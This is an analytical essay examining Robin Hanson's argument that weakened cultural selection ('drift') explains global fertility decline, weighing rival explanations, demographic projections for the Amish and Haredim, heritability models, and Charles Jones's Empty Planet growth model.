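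Hanson told Rutt that he can rarely find a new fact or argument that could have led people to change their norms. He also thinks reasoning about norms is riskier than it looks, because selection tested what people did, not the reasons they gave. A society could thrive on good habits with bad justifications. *Wealth, Reason Weaken Culture* argues that a long period of abstract reasoning exposes the bad justifications and so weakens the habits. This is plausible, but it applies equally to harmful habits with bad justifications, which also survived for centuries. The argument shows that reasoning can damage useful norms, but not how often it does.

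### Three things that drift could mean

Hanson told Rutt that change comes about in one of three ways. People may be following an old programme for responding to circumstances, as animals do when the seasons change. Selection may be favouring some variants over others. Hanson calls everything else drift, which makes his term much broader than the geneticist's, which refers to random changes in how common a gene is. Several of his readers found the word misleading, since nearly all the trends he complains about run in one direction. One reply in the comments on Overcoming Bias was that random drift need not average zero. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson wondered whether "maladaptive culture" would be a better name.

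If d in the equation above is random and averages zero, it pushes some societies towards larger families and others towards smaller ones. But fertility has a downward national trend in 219 countries, which independent random changes would not produce. Random drift could produce it if the world were a single culture that happened to drift towards small families. Most of the decline should then be common to all countries, whereas in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model it comes from the national trends.

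In *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence*, Hanson predicts two trends in addition to random drift. He expects that without selection to hold them in place, farmers' norms will give way to norms closer to those of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and fewer children. He also expects norms to grow more tolerant of laziness and short-sightedness, because selfish choices are the easiest to find.

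A simpler directional explanation is mismatch. Habits that once led to large families stop doing so when circumstances change, much as a moth's way of steering by the moon fails near a lamp. In his 2026 post *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson lists nine candidates. Contraception lets people follow the usual norms about sex and marriage with fewer births. Pensions replace children as security in old age. People now pursue status through long schooling and city life, and relatives who might have helped with a baby live far away. Each of these would lower fertility even without a world monoculture or a decline in war, provided that the separate cultures all got contraceptives, pensions and universities.

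Hanson accepts mismatch as one of two main theories and combines it with his own. In this combined account, new circumstances made old habits stop working well, and weak selection is why the problem continues. This is easier to defend than his original argument, but it claims less, because drift is needed to explain only why low fertility persists, not how it began.

### Selection in the wrong direction

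Culture may also be under strong selection that happens to favour small families. The best-known account is in Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's 2005 book *Not by Genes Alone*, which the blog On Memetics (2025) credits with explaining the fall in fertility. Where children learn mainly from parents and relatives, attitudes that produce large families reach many children. Modern children also learn from teachers, managers and famous people. Adults who put off having children have more time to win such positions, so their attitudes reach more of the next generation than those of parents with large families. A norm of small families can then gain followers from other families faster than it loses them through low birth rates.

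Heidi Colleran and colleagues found some direct evidence of copying in a study of 22 Polish communities, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in 2014. The average education of the women in a community had a larger effect on the decline in family size than a woman's own education did, and less educated women had fewer children when they lived among more educated neighbours. This supports the part of premise 2 that says the change is cultural, but not the idea that norms drift without direction, because the women were moving towards a particular model.

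Researchers also disagree about how much cultural change works by selection. Morin (2016) defends cultural attraction theory, which emphasises that people create and transform their culture. If people in separate societies change what they learn in similar ways, their norms could move in the same direction without any society selecting those norms or copying another.

Some of Hanson's readers describe small-family norms as parasites, which spread between hosts and do better when the hosts devote less to children. The reply on Overcoming Bias was that competition between societies used to keep such norms in check and no longer does. The two views are compatible, but they differ on what would happen if someone tried to restore the old norms. If small-family norms arose only through drift, the restored norms would last, but if they spread because they are good at attracting followers, small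 families would become the norm again.

### Whether the world has one culture

Nation states destroyed much cultural variety. Governments built national schools, armies and labour markets, and Hanson points out that they treated their own peasants much as they treated conquered peoples abroad. His evidence that a single elite culture then formed across nations is weaker. He told Rutt that within a month or two of the outbreak of Covid, officials nearly everywhere had dropped the experts' usual advice for the same new plan. His other examples are that only Iran allows the sale of organs, and that China has not used genetic engineering on any scale to breed cleverer children, though many people expected it to. Rutt objected that the Islamic world differs from the West on religion and the roles of men and women, and that China does things its own way in many areas. Hanson replied that these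 differences do not extend to most areas.

Hanson's best example is the Mormons, who in 1900 had their own family customs and a distinctive fertility rate. The church then decided to integrate its members into American life, and Hanson says their fertility is now about twenty years behind everyone else's and falling at the same rate. He concludes that cultures stay different by being insular.

Other insular places fit this explanation less well. Iran's government has defied Western elites since 1979, but fertility there fell from above six births per woman to below replacement. The UN puts North Korea's fertility at about 1.8, although few of its people have seen a foreign television programme. The North Korean figure is uncertain, but schooling, women's work and contraception are more plausible explanations for small families there than a world elite culture.

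Hanson's argument is also circular. He offers converging fertility as a "nice clear test" of how far cultures have merged, then uses the merger to explain why fertility is low everywhere. To avoid this, he would need to measure cultural variety without counting births, and use that measure to show that fertility falls sooner in places more exposed to elite norms than in equally rich and educated places that are less exposed.

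### How much weaker selection has become

Fewer societies almost certainly die of war or famine now than in the past, but Hanson has no historical data on how quickly selection used to correct harmful norms. In 2026 he asked five AI language models how much faster societies would correct the nine misfirings if cultural evolution were as healthy as it once was. The median answer was about 5.5 times as fast, so he inferred that a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275.

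The figure of 275 years is very weak evidence, because the question presupposed that correction has slowed and the opposite premise led to the opposite result. When one reader asked GPT-5.5 how much faster modern culture would correct its mistakes, the answer was that institutions would adapt two to five times as fast as in the past and demographic selection would work at about its old speed.

The timing also poses a problem for Hanson's explanation. France's birth rate began to fall in the eighteenth century, when Europe still had frequent wars, poor harvests and many peasant cultures. Over the next hundred years France's population shrank relative to Germany's, but this did not deter Germans from having smaller families soon afterwards. Either selection between societies was already too weak to prevent such declines, or it had never been very effective at preventing them.

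Migration further weakens cultural selection against low fertility. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether cultural evolution would ever have selected against a habit that harms other countries. Rich countries with low fertility can keep growing by attracting immigrants, and a culture with few births can last a long time if children born into other cultures adopt it.

The most common objection is that selection is already working. Communities such as the Amish have many children, most of whom stay, while everyone else shrinks. Hanson accepts these facts. In *Our Big Oops* he calls differences in fertility the main remaining selection pressure, and says that it takes centuries to take effect. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that nothing corrects low fertility. Hanson fears that the present civilisation will be lost during the correction. He also expects the communities that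 replace it to grow rich, merge into a new monoculture and go wrong in the same way.

### Whether "maladaptive" means "bad"

A maladaptive trait tends to reduce the numbers or survival of those who have it, but calling a trait maladaptive does not mean it is morally bad. Hanson compiled a list of 32 cultural trends in *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* so that people could vote on which were maladaptive. The list includes the abolition of slavery, less racism and more democracy. Few people would want slavery back even if its abolition turned out to reduce a society's numbers.

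*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an essay on a talk that Hanson gave in 2024, questions why it would be a problem for humanity if the Amish replaced liberal societies, since evolution would be doing exactly what it should. It argues that the losses Hanson mentions, such as liberality and innovation, are losses only to people who already value them. Hanson agreed in the comments, saying that people value things about their culture that would disappear if a very different one replaced it, and that he talks about evolution to show them that the threat is real.

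That answer works, but it means that people can use the theory of cultural evolution to predict which values will last, not to judge which ones deserve to. One reader gave the example of caring more about one's own group than about strangers. Competition might well favour that value, which would give somebody who thinks everyone's welfare matters equally a reason to want less cultural competition. Hanson needs an ordinary moral case for the things he wants to save, and then a case that more adaptive norms would save them. The example of the Amish shows that such norms wouldn't necessarily do so.

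Readers have also asked what symptoms of decay there are besides low fertility, and Hanson suggests mental illness, drug addiction, tangled laws and overspending on education and medicine. All of these have rival explanations. Richer people may spend more on schooling because they are competing for the same good jobs, and nobody knows how common mental illness was among eighteenth-century peasants. Low fertility is the only symptom that clearly reduces a society's numbers, but it also led Hanson to the theory, so the theory has not yet been confirmed by an independent symptom.

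### Lindsey's doubt about a single cause

Brink Lindsey, a policy writer who agrees with Hanson about much of this, doubts that a single process has been lowering fertility since the eighteenth century. Lindsey, whom Hanson quotes at length on Overcoming Bias, points out that late marriage, late childbearing and falling marriage rates are mostly new. The causes of the fall from six children per family to two may have little to do with the causes of the current fall from two to one. If so, the more recent causes may be shallower and easier to reverse.

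Hanson answers that the immediate causes vary between times and places, but he thinks it unlikely that a long series of unrelated causes would all lower fertility. He grants that if the pattern were a coincidence, there would be more hope of a reversal.

Many different causes can also follow from one background change, such as rising incomes and longer schooling, without any fault in cultural evolution. A reader of the exchange proposed that children are no longer useful to their parents as farm workers or as support in old age. That accounts well for the fall from large families to small ones, but less well for the continued fall in countries where children had stopped being useful generations earlier. The baby boom also supports Lindsey's view, since births should not have risen for years in some of the world's richest countries under a pressure that had been building for two centuries.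 On present evidence, his account of the causes is the stronger one, but he offers less reason to think that the recent causes are easy to reverse, and South Korea's government has not found a way to do so.

Rejecting drift therefore does little to weaken premise 1. Contraception, long schooling and pensions will persist, and norms will keep spreading from the highly educated to everyone else. But rejecting drift does remove Hanson's reason for thinking that the problem affects every shared norm and that any successor civilisation would develop it too. If low fertility has ordinary causes, a society might fix it without first repairing cultural evolution.

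### Remedies

Hanson's proposals have changed along with his diagnosis. To address fertility alone, he would have governments pay parents. In *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* he suggests giving them a transferable share of the taxes their children will one day pay, which they could sell for money while the children are small. The government would in effect be borrowing against the children's future taxes to pay their parents.

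To address drift itself, he considers repairing the four conditions in the table. A return of war or poverty would restore selection, though he mentions both mainly for completeness. The world could split into dozens of insular cultures that still traded with each other. Economic growth could slow to one doubling in two centuries, or people could come to treat cultural activists as villains. Markets could take over marriage, child-rearing, law and government. He polled people on eight such fixes, asking them to rate each as desirable, helpful, easy and likely. Letting capitalism run everything and fragmenting the world ranked highest. A world of human-level AIs competing for subsistence wages ranked last, which surprised him because people often tell him that AI will solve the problem.

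A different approach is to fix values in place. Hanson observes in *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* that English changed more between Shakespeare's last play and 1818 than it has since, and he credits dictionaries and formal grammar with slowing the change. Explicit codes of norms might do the same for values. He would enforce a chosen value through futarchy, a form of government he invented. Traders bet on which policies will raise an agreed measure, and the government adopts the policies they favour. The measure might be how soon a million people live in space, a goal that a collapsing civilisation would miss. Futarchy is only now getting small trials, after 25 years. A reader also remarked on Overcoming Bias that people who want small families could use a device for locking in values just as well.

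By July 2026 he had settled on steering culture deliberately. People would have to learn how to manage cultures (perhaps starting with companies), build governments competent enough to do it on a large scale, and come to value adaptation more. On Overcoming Bias, he calls the last of these the hardest.

The interviewer at Nothing Human noted that every solution faces an obstacle. New cults would add variety, but people hate cults. Governments could try to shape norms for survival, but Social Darwinists wanted that a century ago, and the memory has put people off. Hanson's reasoning also seemed circular, because he wants to protect parts of modern culture from natural selection while saying that resistance to natural selection is killing that culture.

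Hanson adds, in *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, that a group trying one set of these approaches would have to insulate itself from the norms of the wider world. Insulation would help only if outside influence lowers fertility. People in an insulated country that kept its contraceptives, schools and pensions might go on having small families for as long as everyone else. Paying parents depends less on the theory being right, and Hanson told Lindsey he would recommend it either way. Even if nobody can identify the causes, large payments would at least give millions of couples a reason to look for ways around them.

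## Whether high-fertility groups would reverse the decline

Hanson expects the decline to end once insular high-fertility groups are numerous enough to make world population rise again. A group that rejects new technology usually suffers because its neighbours get richer and stronger. If innovation stopped, he writes on Overcoming Bias, such groups would "suffer little for resisting absent innovation". He told one reader that he meant this as a naive projection of current trends, which he thinks is more likely than any other specific scenario but still not very likely.

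If he is right, fertility will not stay below replacement forever. Whether technology stagnates would then depend on how the new majority used its larger population.

### How fast a group can grow

The growth of an insular group depends on how many children its members have, how many of those children stay, and how many outsiders join. If hardly anyone joins, each generation is

M = r × TFR/2.1

times the size of the one before, where r is the share of children who stay. A group of 250,000 people growing at 3.6 per cent a year would number about 8.6 million after 100 years and about 300 million after 200. These groups marry young, so 28 years is a reasonable length for a generation. Growth of 3.6 per cent a year then means that M is 2.7, which a group could achieve with 6.3 children per woman if 90 per cent of them stayed. The table shows what happens to the same 250,000 people if fewer children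 stay or women have fewer of them.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per year | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 90% | 3.6% | 8.6 million | about 300 million |
| 6.3 | 70% | 2.7% | 3.5 million | 49 million |
| 5 | 85% | 2.5% | 3.1 million | 38 million |
| 4 | 85% | 1.7% | 1.4 million | 8 million |
| 3 | 70% | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

A group with three children per woman doesn't grow if three in ten leave. A gradual fall in fertility also makes a large difference over centuries. If fertility in the first row's group fell by a tenth each generation, the group would peak at about 44 million after 280 years. If it fell by a fifth each generation, the group would peak at under 4 million after 140 years.

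### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox today

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America. They have five or more children per family on average, at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders join. These figures roughly match the table's third row, and the Amish population did grow by 2.5 per cent in the latest year.

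The Amish population used to grow faster. In 2022 Vision Monday reported an annual increase of 12,150, or 3.4 per cent. But the annual estimates are rough. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) points out that the settlement in Holmes County, Ohio, apparently lost 265 people while gaining ten church districts. Average growth since 2022 has been about 3 per cent a year, so one slow year is weak evidence of a lasting change. Sojourners reported an older forecast that the Amish would pass one million around 2050. They would now need to grow by about 3.7 per cent a year to reach one million by then, and at 3 per cent they would reach about 860,000.

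Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are more numerous and grow faster. Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2025) puts their number in Israel at 1.45 million, or 14.3 per cent of the population, and their growth at about 4.2 per cent a year. Haredi women averaged 7.5 children in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* gives figures of 1.26 million people and 6.1 children per woman, the lowest rate in 43 years.

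A fall from 7.5 to 6.5 in 18 years amounts to about a fifth per generation, the faster of the two declines worked out above. Most of the fall came early, since the average was already 6.5 in 2014–2018, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Опубликованы актуальные данные о положении ультраортодоксального сектора* (2026). Contact with modern life also does not necessarily lower fertility quickly. The demographer Lyman Stone estimates that married Yiddish speakers in the United States, most of them ultra-Orthodox, would average 8.2 children at current rates, even though contraception is common among the ultra-Orthodox.

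Most Haredi children also stay Haredi. Among Israelis aged 20 to 34 who grew up Haredi, 13.5 per cent of men and 9.6 per cent of women no longer call themselves Haredi, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former haredim an overlooked group in IDF draft debate, report finds*. The share who leave has been rising. The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle* puts it at 12.5 per cent for those born between 1997 and 2001, the highest in decades. Few outsiders join to replace them. Pew Research Center found that people who had joined the Haredim were less than about 1 per cent of Israeli Jews.

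Even when a high-fertility group loses members at a low rate, the losses accumulate over time. Israel's official projections imply about 50 Haredim for every 100 other Jews in 2059, but the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, expects closer to 35 after accounting for people who change their level of observance.

At present retention rates, growth would stop only if fertility fell to about 2.5 among the Amish and 2.4 among the Haredim, and neither group is near that point. But together they number only about 1.9 million. If they grew by 3 per cent a year while the other 8.3 billion people in the world shrank by 1 per cent a year, world population would keep falling for about 185 years, until the two groups made up a quarter of it. By then only 1.7 billion people would be left. Other high-fertility groups would bring the turning point forward, and falling fertility in these two would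 delay it. The timing fits Hanson's forecast of a decline lasting several centuries, but only if the two groups together keep growing by 3 per cent a year for six or seven generations. The Haredim now grow faster than that, but their fertility is lower than it was two decades ago, and the Amish grew more slowly than 3 per cent in the latest year.

### Inherited fertility and its limits

Fertility might recover without any insular groups. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that people from large families tend to have more children themselves, partly for genetic reasons, and that they make up a growing share of each generation. Twin and family studies attribute between 20 and 40 per cent of the variation in family size in modern populations to genes. Collins and Page take 30 per cent and put it into the UN's forecasting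 model, in place of the rule that fertility settles at a long-run level. In each five-year step, fertility f changes by

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

plus a random error. Here h² is the heritability of 0.3, g is the six steps in a generation, and θ is the number of children in the average child's family. This is larger than the average woman's number of children, because large families contain more of the children.

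Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly f + 1. The equation then adds 0.3/6, or 0.05 children per woman, every five years, whatever the starting level, so fertility rises by one child per woman per century and never levels off. This is why they project a world fertility rate of 2.21 at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 in the UN's model, and a population of 12.4 billion that is still growing.

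The equation implies that American fertility should have risen by about 0.1 since the early 2010s, but it has fallen by about 0.3. Collins made a similar forecast in an earlier working paper with Oliver Richards. First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* quotes that paper's proposal that a then-recent rise in developed countries was the start of a return to above-replacement fertility, but most of those countries now have lower fertility than they did then. Selection may still be raising fertility, but something else has had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

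*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc, Geruso, Spears and colleagues, 2022) shows that a population can shrink even if daughters resemble their mothers in fertility. Its model has a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. If nobody switches from low to high, the high-fertility type grows only when its number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of those daughters who stay high-fertility, exceeds one. This product has the same formula as M.

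In their example, people switch between high and low fertility in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, 80 per cent of whom stay high-fertility, and low-fertility women have 0.33, 75 per cent of whom stay low-fertility. The population shrinks by only 1.3 per cent per generation in the long run, and it would grow if 82 per cent of the high-fertility women's daughters stayed high-fertility instead of 80. The example shows that growth isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that decline is likely.

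Arenberg and colleagues' stronger evidence is that fertility is falling in high-fertility populations too. They compared women born from the 1950s to the 1980s in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for 60 per cent of the world's births, and found that fertility had fallen in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and type of settlement, and found that fertility had fallen in every group. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, a similar fall to that among other women. The share of Americans who say they are religious has also shrunk.

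The two papers disagree mainly about whether new reasons to have fewer children will keep appearing. Collins and Page assume that none will, but admit that this might be wrong. Arenberg and colleagues let desired fertility keep falling. Both papers build on *Correlations in fertility across generations*, in which Kolk, Cownden and Enquist modelled low fertility as a lifestyle that people copy. In their model, after such a lifestyle spreads, the people who resist it have more children and fertility recovers, unless another such lifestyle appears first. The record of the past two centuries favours Arenberg and colleagues for the world as a whole, since new reasons have kept appearing.

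It is weaker evidence about the Amish, who have already resisted many of those lifestyles. With five children per woman and 85 per cent staying, they have an M of 2.0, far above the threshold of one. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) simulate ten generations and find that religious groups with high fertility and high retention eventually make the total population grow, with Muslims becoming the largest tradition. But their simulated American population grows when they divide it by religion and shrinks when they divide it by race. The religious version uses the completed family sizes of older women and the racial version uses the lower birth rates of 2023, so the direction of the total depends heavily on the choice of data. It is therefore much safer to forecast that high-fertility groups will gain share than that the total will rise.

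### The comparison with early Christians

Hanson cites Christianity as a historical precedent. He thinks Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire through high fertility, mainly by doubling their numbers every 40 years for 300 years. One of his readers traced the argument to the sociologist Rodney Stark's book *The Rise of Christianity*.

Stark's numbers imply much faster growth than Hanson's. He starts with about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and reaches about six million by 300, which means doubling roughly every 20 years. At Hanson's rate, 1,000 people would have become fewer than 200,000 over the same period.

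Births alone can't account for growth as fast as Stark estimates. So many Roman children died that a woman who lived through her childbearing years needed about five births to replace herself and her partner. For the Christian population to double every 20 years without converts, each such woman would have needed about 13 births. Even Hanson's slower growth rate would have required about eight. Stark thinks Christians did have more children than pagans, and that more of them survived epidemics because churches nursed the sick, but he wrote of Christian fertility that "the literature is empty". He attributes most of the growth to conversion, as people followed friends and relatives into the church.

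Early Christians are a poor model for the Amish, who live apart from the wider society and recruit almost nobody. Early Christians lived in cities among pagans and converted them. Christianity's success shows that a small religious minority can take over a large society within three centuries, but not that it can do so by having children. Converts also bring skills from the wider society, which an insular group would have to teach or do without.

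### What a recovery would mean for technology

Both groups now rely on an economy that other people run. The Amish sell to outsiders and buy manufactured goods from them, and most leave school at about 14. But little of what they need from outside is very complex. A shrinking population would also help them by making farmland cheaper, since families already leave Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, because of land prices. The Amish could probably keep growing even with much worse medicine. If a third of all children died before adulthood, replacement fertility would be about 3.1, and a group that averaged five children per woman and kept 85 per cent of those who survived would still grow by more than a third each generation.

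The Haredim in Israel are more exposed because they rely on state support. NEWSru.co.il reports that the state spends 17,890 shekels a month on the average Haredi household and 13,358 on other Jewish households, while Haredi households pay less than a quarter as much income tax. Where the father studies in a kollel, a religious academy for married men, benefits provide about 30 per cent of the family's income. Taxpayers can support this while the Haredim are 14 per cent of the population, but could not if they became a majority. Almost one in four Israelis will be Haredi by 2050, according to an Israel Democracy Institute report described in Tercatin's *There is a need for a new, equitable social contract*. Either more Haredi men will work or their families will have to live on less, and either change might lower fertility.

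Cahaner and Malach put the employment rate of Haredi women at 81 per cent, up from just over half in 2002. Among girls, 77 per cent now take at least one school-leaving exam, up from 31 per cent in 2008–2009, but only 16 per cent of boys do. The number of men in full-time religious study grew by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, faster than the Haredi population.

Haredi men's employment rose from 37 per cent in 2003 to 52 per cent in 2016, then stopped rising for about ten years. NEWSru.co.il's *Санкции против уклонистов привели к росту занятости мужчин-ультраортодоксов* (2026) reports that it reached a record 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and attributes the increase to the loss of subsidies for men who avoid military service. The record is doubtful, because a new method adds between 1 and 1.6 points to the figure and the previous high was 56.7 per cent. But the rise of about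 four points in a year is real, and it suggests that Haredi men respond to financial incentives.

Haredi employment in technical work is growing from a low base. The Jerusalem Post's *The rate of young Haredim in tech has tripled* reports a large increase among the young, but only 5 per cent of employed Haredi men work in high tech, against 19 per cent of other Jewish men. On this evidence, a world repopulated by Haredim would have some engineers, who would learn most of their skills outside the boys' schools, and far fewer researchers per person than rich countries have now.

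People who leave high-fertility groups are another source of researchers. The Israel Democracy Institute projected that about 420,000 people would leave the Haredi sector between 2017 and 2067. If a group like the Haredim repopulated the world, people outside the group would settle at about 15 per cent of the population, or more than a billion people in a world of eight billion. This assumes that the group has 6.5 children per woman, that 11.5 per cent of those children leave, and that the leavers and their descendants have 1.6 children per woman.

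People who leave high-fertility groups would start at a disadvantage. The Jerusalem Post reports that 77 per cent of Israeli men who have left the Haredim have jobs, but only 8.4 per cent of those in work are in high tech, largely because they missed mathematics and English at school. Their children could go to ordinary schools if those schools had survived two centuries of decline.

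## Why growth models stall when the population shrinks

Using an idea doesn't use it up, so people who did no research could still benefit from everything earlier researchers had found. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and it is why growth theorists care how many people there are. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) illustrates it with office software. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

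A worker's income therefore depends on machines per worker and on the total number of ideas, not ideas per worker. Suppose the population doubles, along with its factories and machines. With the same ideas, output would double too, and the average person would be no richer. But twice as many people would be looking for ideas, and everyone could use whatever any of them found. This is the theory behind premise 3, that more people means more ideas for each person to use. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for a theory of growth based on this property of ideas.

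Ideas also cross borders. Jones points out that nobody thinks Singapore or Luxembourg grows only because of what its own researchers invent. South Korea's population could shrink for decades and the country could still benefit from foreign inventions. The relevant population is the combined total for all the countries that produce ideas.

### Jones's equations

In his 2022 paper, Jones describes such a world with three equations:

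Y = A^σ × N

Ȧ/A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

In the first equation, Y is total output, N is population and A is the stock of ideas. Dividing by N shows that income per person is A^σ, where σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Nobody can count ideas directly, so Jones sets σ to 1 in his examples, which makes A equal to productivity.

The second equation is the idea production function. Ȧ is the yearly increase in the stock of ideas, A, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate. The constant α measures how good people are at finding ideas. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as much. If it is lower, they find less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

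In the third equation, population falls from its starting size N₀ at a constant rate η, where t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. Everyone in this simple version both works and looks for ideas. Jones notes that the results would be the same if a fixed share of people had research jobs.

Growth theorists disagree about β. In Romer's original model, which is "fully endogenous", β is zero and a constant number of people can keep productivity growing at a constant rate forever. In a semi-endogenous model β is above zero, so each 1 per cent improvement takes more work than the last, and growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

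### How high the ceiling is

Take the fully endogenous case first, with λ equal to 1. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to population. If population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate shrinks by 1 per cent a year too, from 1 per cent now to 0.99 per cent next year and so on. Let g₀ be growth in income per person today. Adding up all future growth gives g₀/η, which is finite, so income per person approaches a ceiling of

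y*/y₀ = e^(g₀/η)

where y₀ is income today and y* is the ceiling. Jones's main example has growth starting at 1 per cent a year and population falling by 1 per cent a year. The exponent is then 1, and income ends up about 2.7 times as high as today.

If a population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all its future years of life add up to 100 years at its present size. A hundred years of growth at 1 per cent a year multiplies income by 2.7.

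The semi-endogenous case allows the same 100 years' worth of searching, but the searching gets less productive. Solving the equations gives

y*/y₀ = (1 + g₀/(γη))^(γ/λ), where γ = λσ/β

Here γ measures how much a larger number of researchers eventually raises income. If it is one third, doubling the number of researchers raises everyone's income by about 26 per cent in the long run. Jones uses two sets of estimates to calculate the ceiling on income. It is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's income, with β = 3 and λ = 1, and about 1.9 times with β = 2 and λ = 0.75. Under the first set, doubling living standards would take about 233 years of research at today's population. A population shrinking by 1 per cent a year will only ever do the equivalent of 100 more years, so its living standards never double.

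Jones calls both outcomes the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. The ceiling on income depends on the initial growth rate, and much more so in the fully endogenous case, where β is zero. Jones's paper assumes initial growth of 1 per cent, but an earlier version assumed 2 per cent. The higher rate raises the ceiling from 2.7 to 7.4 times today's income in the fully endogenous case, but only from 1.6 to 1.9 times in the semi-endogenous case with β = 3. The ceiling is lower if population falls faster. If the world's total fertility rate settled at 1.05, population would halve every 30 years and the ceiling with β = 3 would be only about 1.3 times today's income.

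In Jones's example, there would be no ceiling if β were −1. Growth would stay at 1 per cent for ever, because each discovery would make later ones easier by just enough to offset the loss of people.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They treated the growth rate of productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and looked for cases where they could measure both growth and research. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or 35 per cent growth a year. Sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period studied as at the start.

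Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises their other cases before arguing against their conclusion. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on raising them grew sixfold to twenty-fourfold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. The blog Nintil reports that a 2020 follow-up using the same method found a similar decline in research productivity at firms in Germany and China.

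In these cases β is roughly the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of productivity. For chips it is only about 0.2, because density grew much faster than research, even though research rose eighteenfold. For corn and soybeans it is 6 or 7. Jones uses 3 for the whole economy. The evidence also counts against a β of zero, because growth would then have accelerated as the number of researchers rose, and it didn't.

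Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute what this means. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and separated the step of turning research into ideas from that of turning ideas into growth, which Bloom and colleagues had combined. They found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research has risen, and that firms that patent more still grow faster, by about as much as before. But the growth that remains after accounting for patents has fallen.

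A firm can split one invention into several patents, so a rising count might only mean that each patent covers a smaller idea. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study addressed this by counting breakthrough patents, whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms obtained about three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977, yet the stock market's valuation of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which productive firms no longer take customers from unproductive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, likewise finds that research has become more effective at raising a firm's output. It suggests that inventions now become obsolete faster and that firms face more technological rivalry.

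This dispute matters a lot for policy but less for the Empty Planet result. Jones's equations depend on a link from research to living standards, and that link has weakened whichever step is responsible. If the cause is poor competition, governments might be able to repair it, and the ceiling would rise towards the fully endogenous figure of 2.7. But a ceiling would remain, because even β = 0 produces one. Only a β well below zero would remove it, and none of these studies finds that for the economy as a whole.

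The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* is more hopeful. It argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth has sped up over the long run. That is a fair description of history. But the post counts an increase in the total resources people put into the search as part of getting better, and for most of history this increase came with a growing population.

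### How soon progress slows

Because the ceiling is far away, how fast knowledge approaches it matters as much as how high it is. Jones measures this speed by the time knowledge takes to get halfway from its present level to the ceiling. His paper gives 85 to 133 years for the semi-endogenous cases and about 250 years for the fully endogenous one, but these figures follow from his formula only if population falls by half a per cent a year. At the 1 per cent used in his example, the formula gives 49 to 73 years and 97 years respectively, so about half of the remaining progress would take place within the first century.

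The table compares this case with a constant and a growing population. In all three columns, β is 3, λ is 1 and income starts growing at 1 per cent a year. The entries show income per person as a multiple of today's.

| Years from now | Population falls 1% a year | Constant population | Population grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| 200 | 1.53 | 1.91 | 2.72 |
| 500 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 7.62 |
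| Eventually | 1.59 | no limit | no limit |

With a constant population, income would still be growing after 500 years, but only by about 0.06 per cent a year. In the first century, growth slows mostly because ideas get harder to find, and a shrinking population makes the slowdown only somewhat worse. Over 500 years, population size makes a very large difference. The model therefore supports Hanson's claim that innovation would nearly stop if the population shrank, but it also implies that progress would be very slow by present standards even if the population stayed constant.

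*Actually, the problem in the world is that there are too many rich people*, another forum post, calls the outcome "far from apocalyptic" because income levels off instead of falling. Sam Kortum, a growth theorist at Yale who discussed Jones's paper at a conference in 2022, felt wistful imagining the last million people on Earth, but wasn't sure he cared if they were only 2.7 times richer than people today.

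Jones assumes that ideas last forever and that everybody has some chance of finding them in the course of ordinary work. Both assumptions make the outlook better than it might be. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026), some knowledge becomes obsolete each year, so in the long run a constant population can at most maintain the knowledge it has. In Romer's 1990 model, research is a separate activity that people take up only if they can sell enough of what they invent. If the population is too small, nobody does research, and even a constant population could stop inventing.

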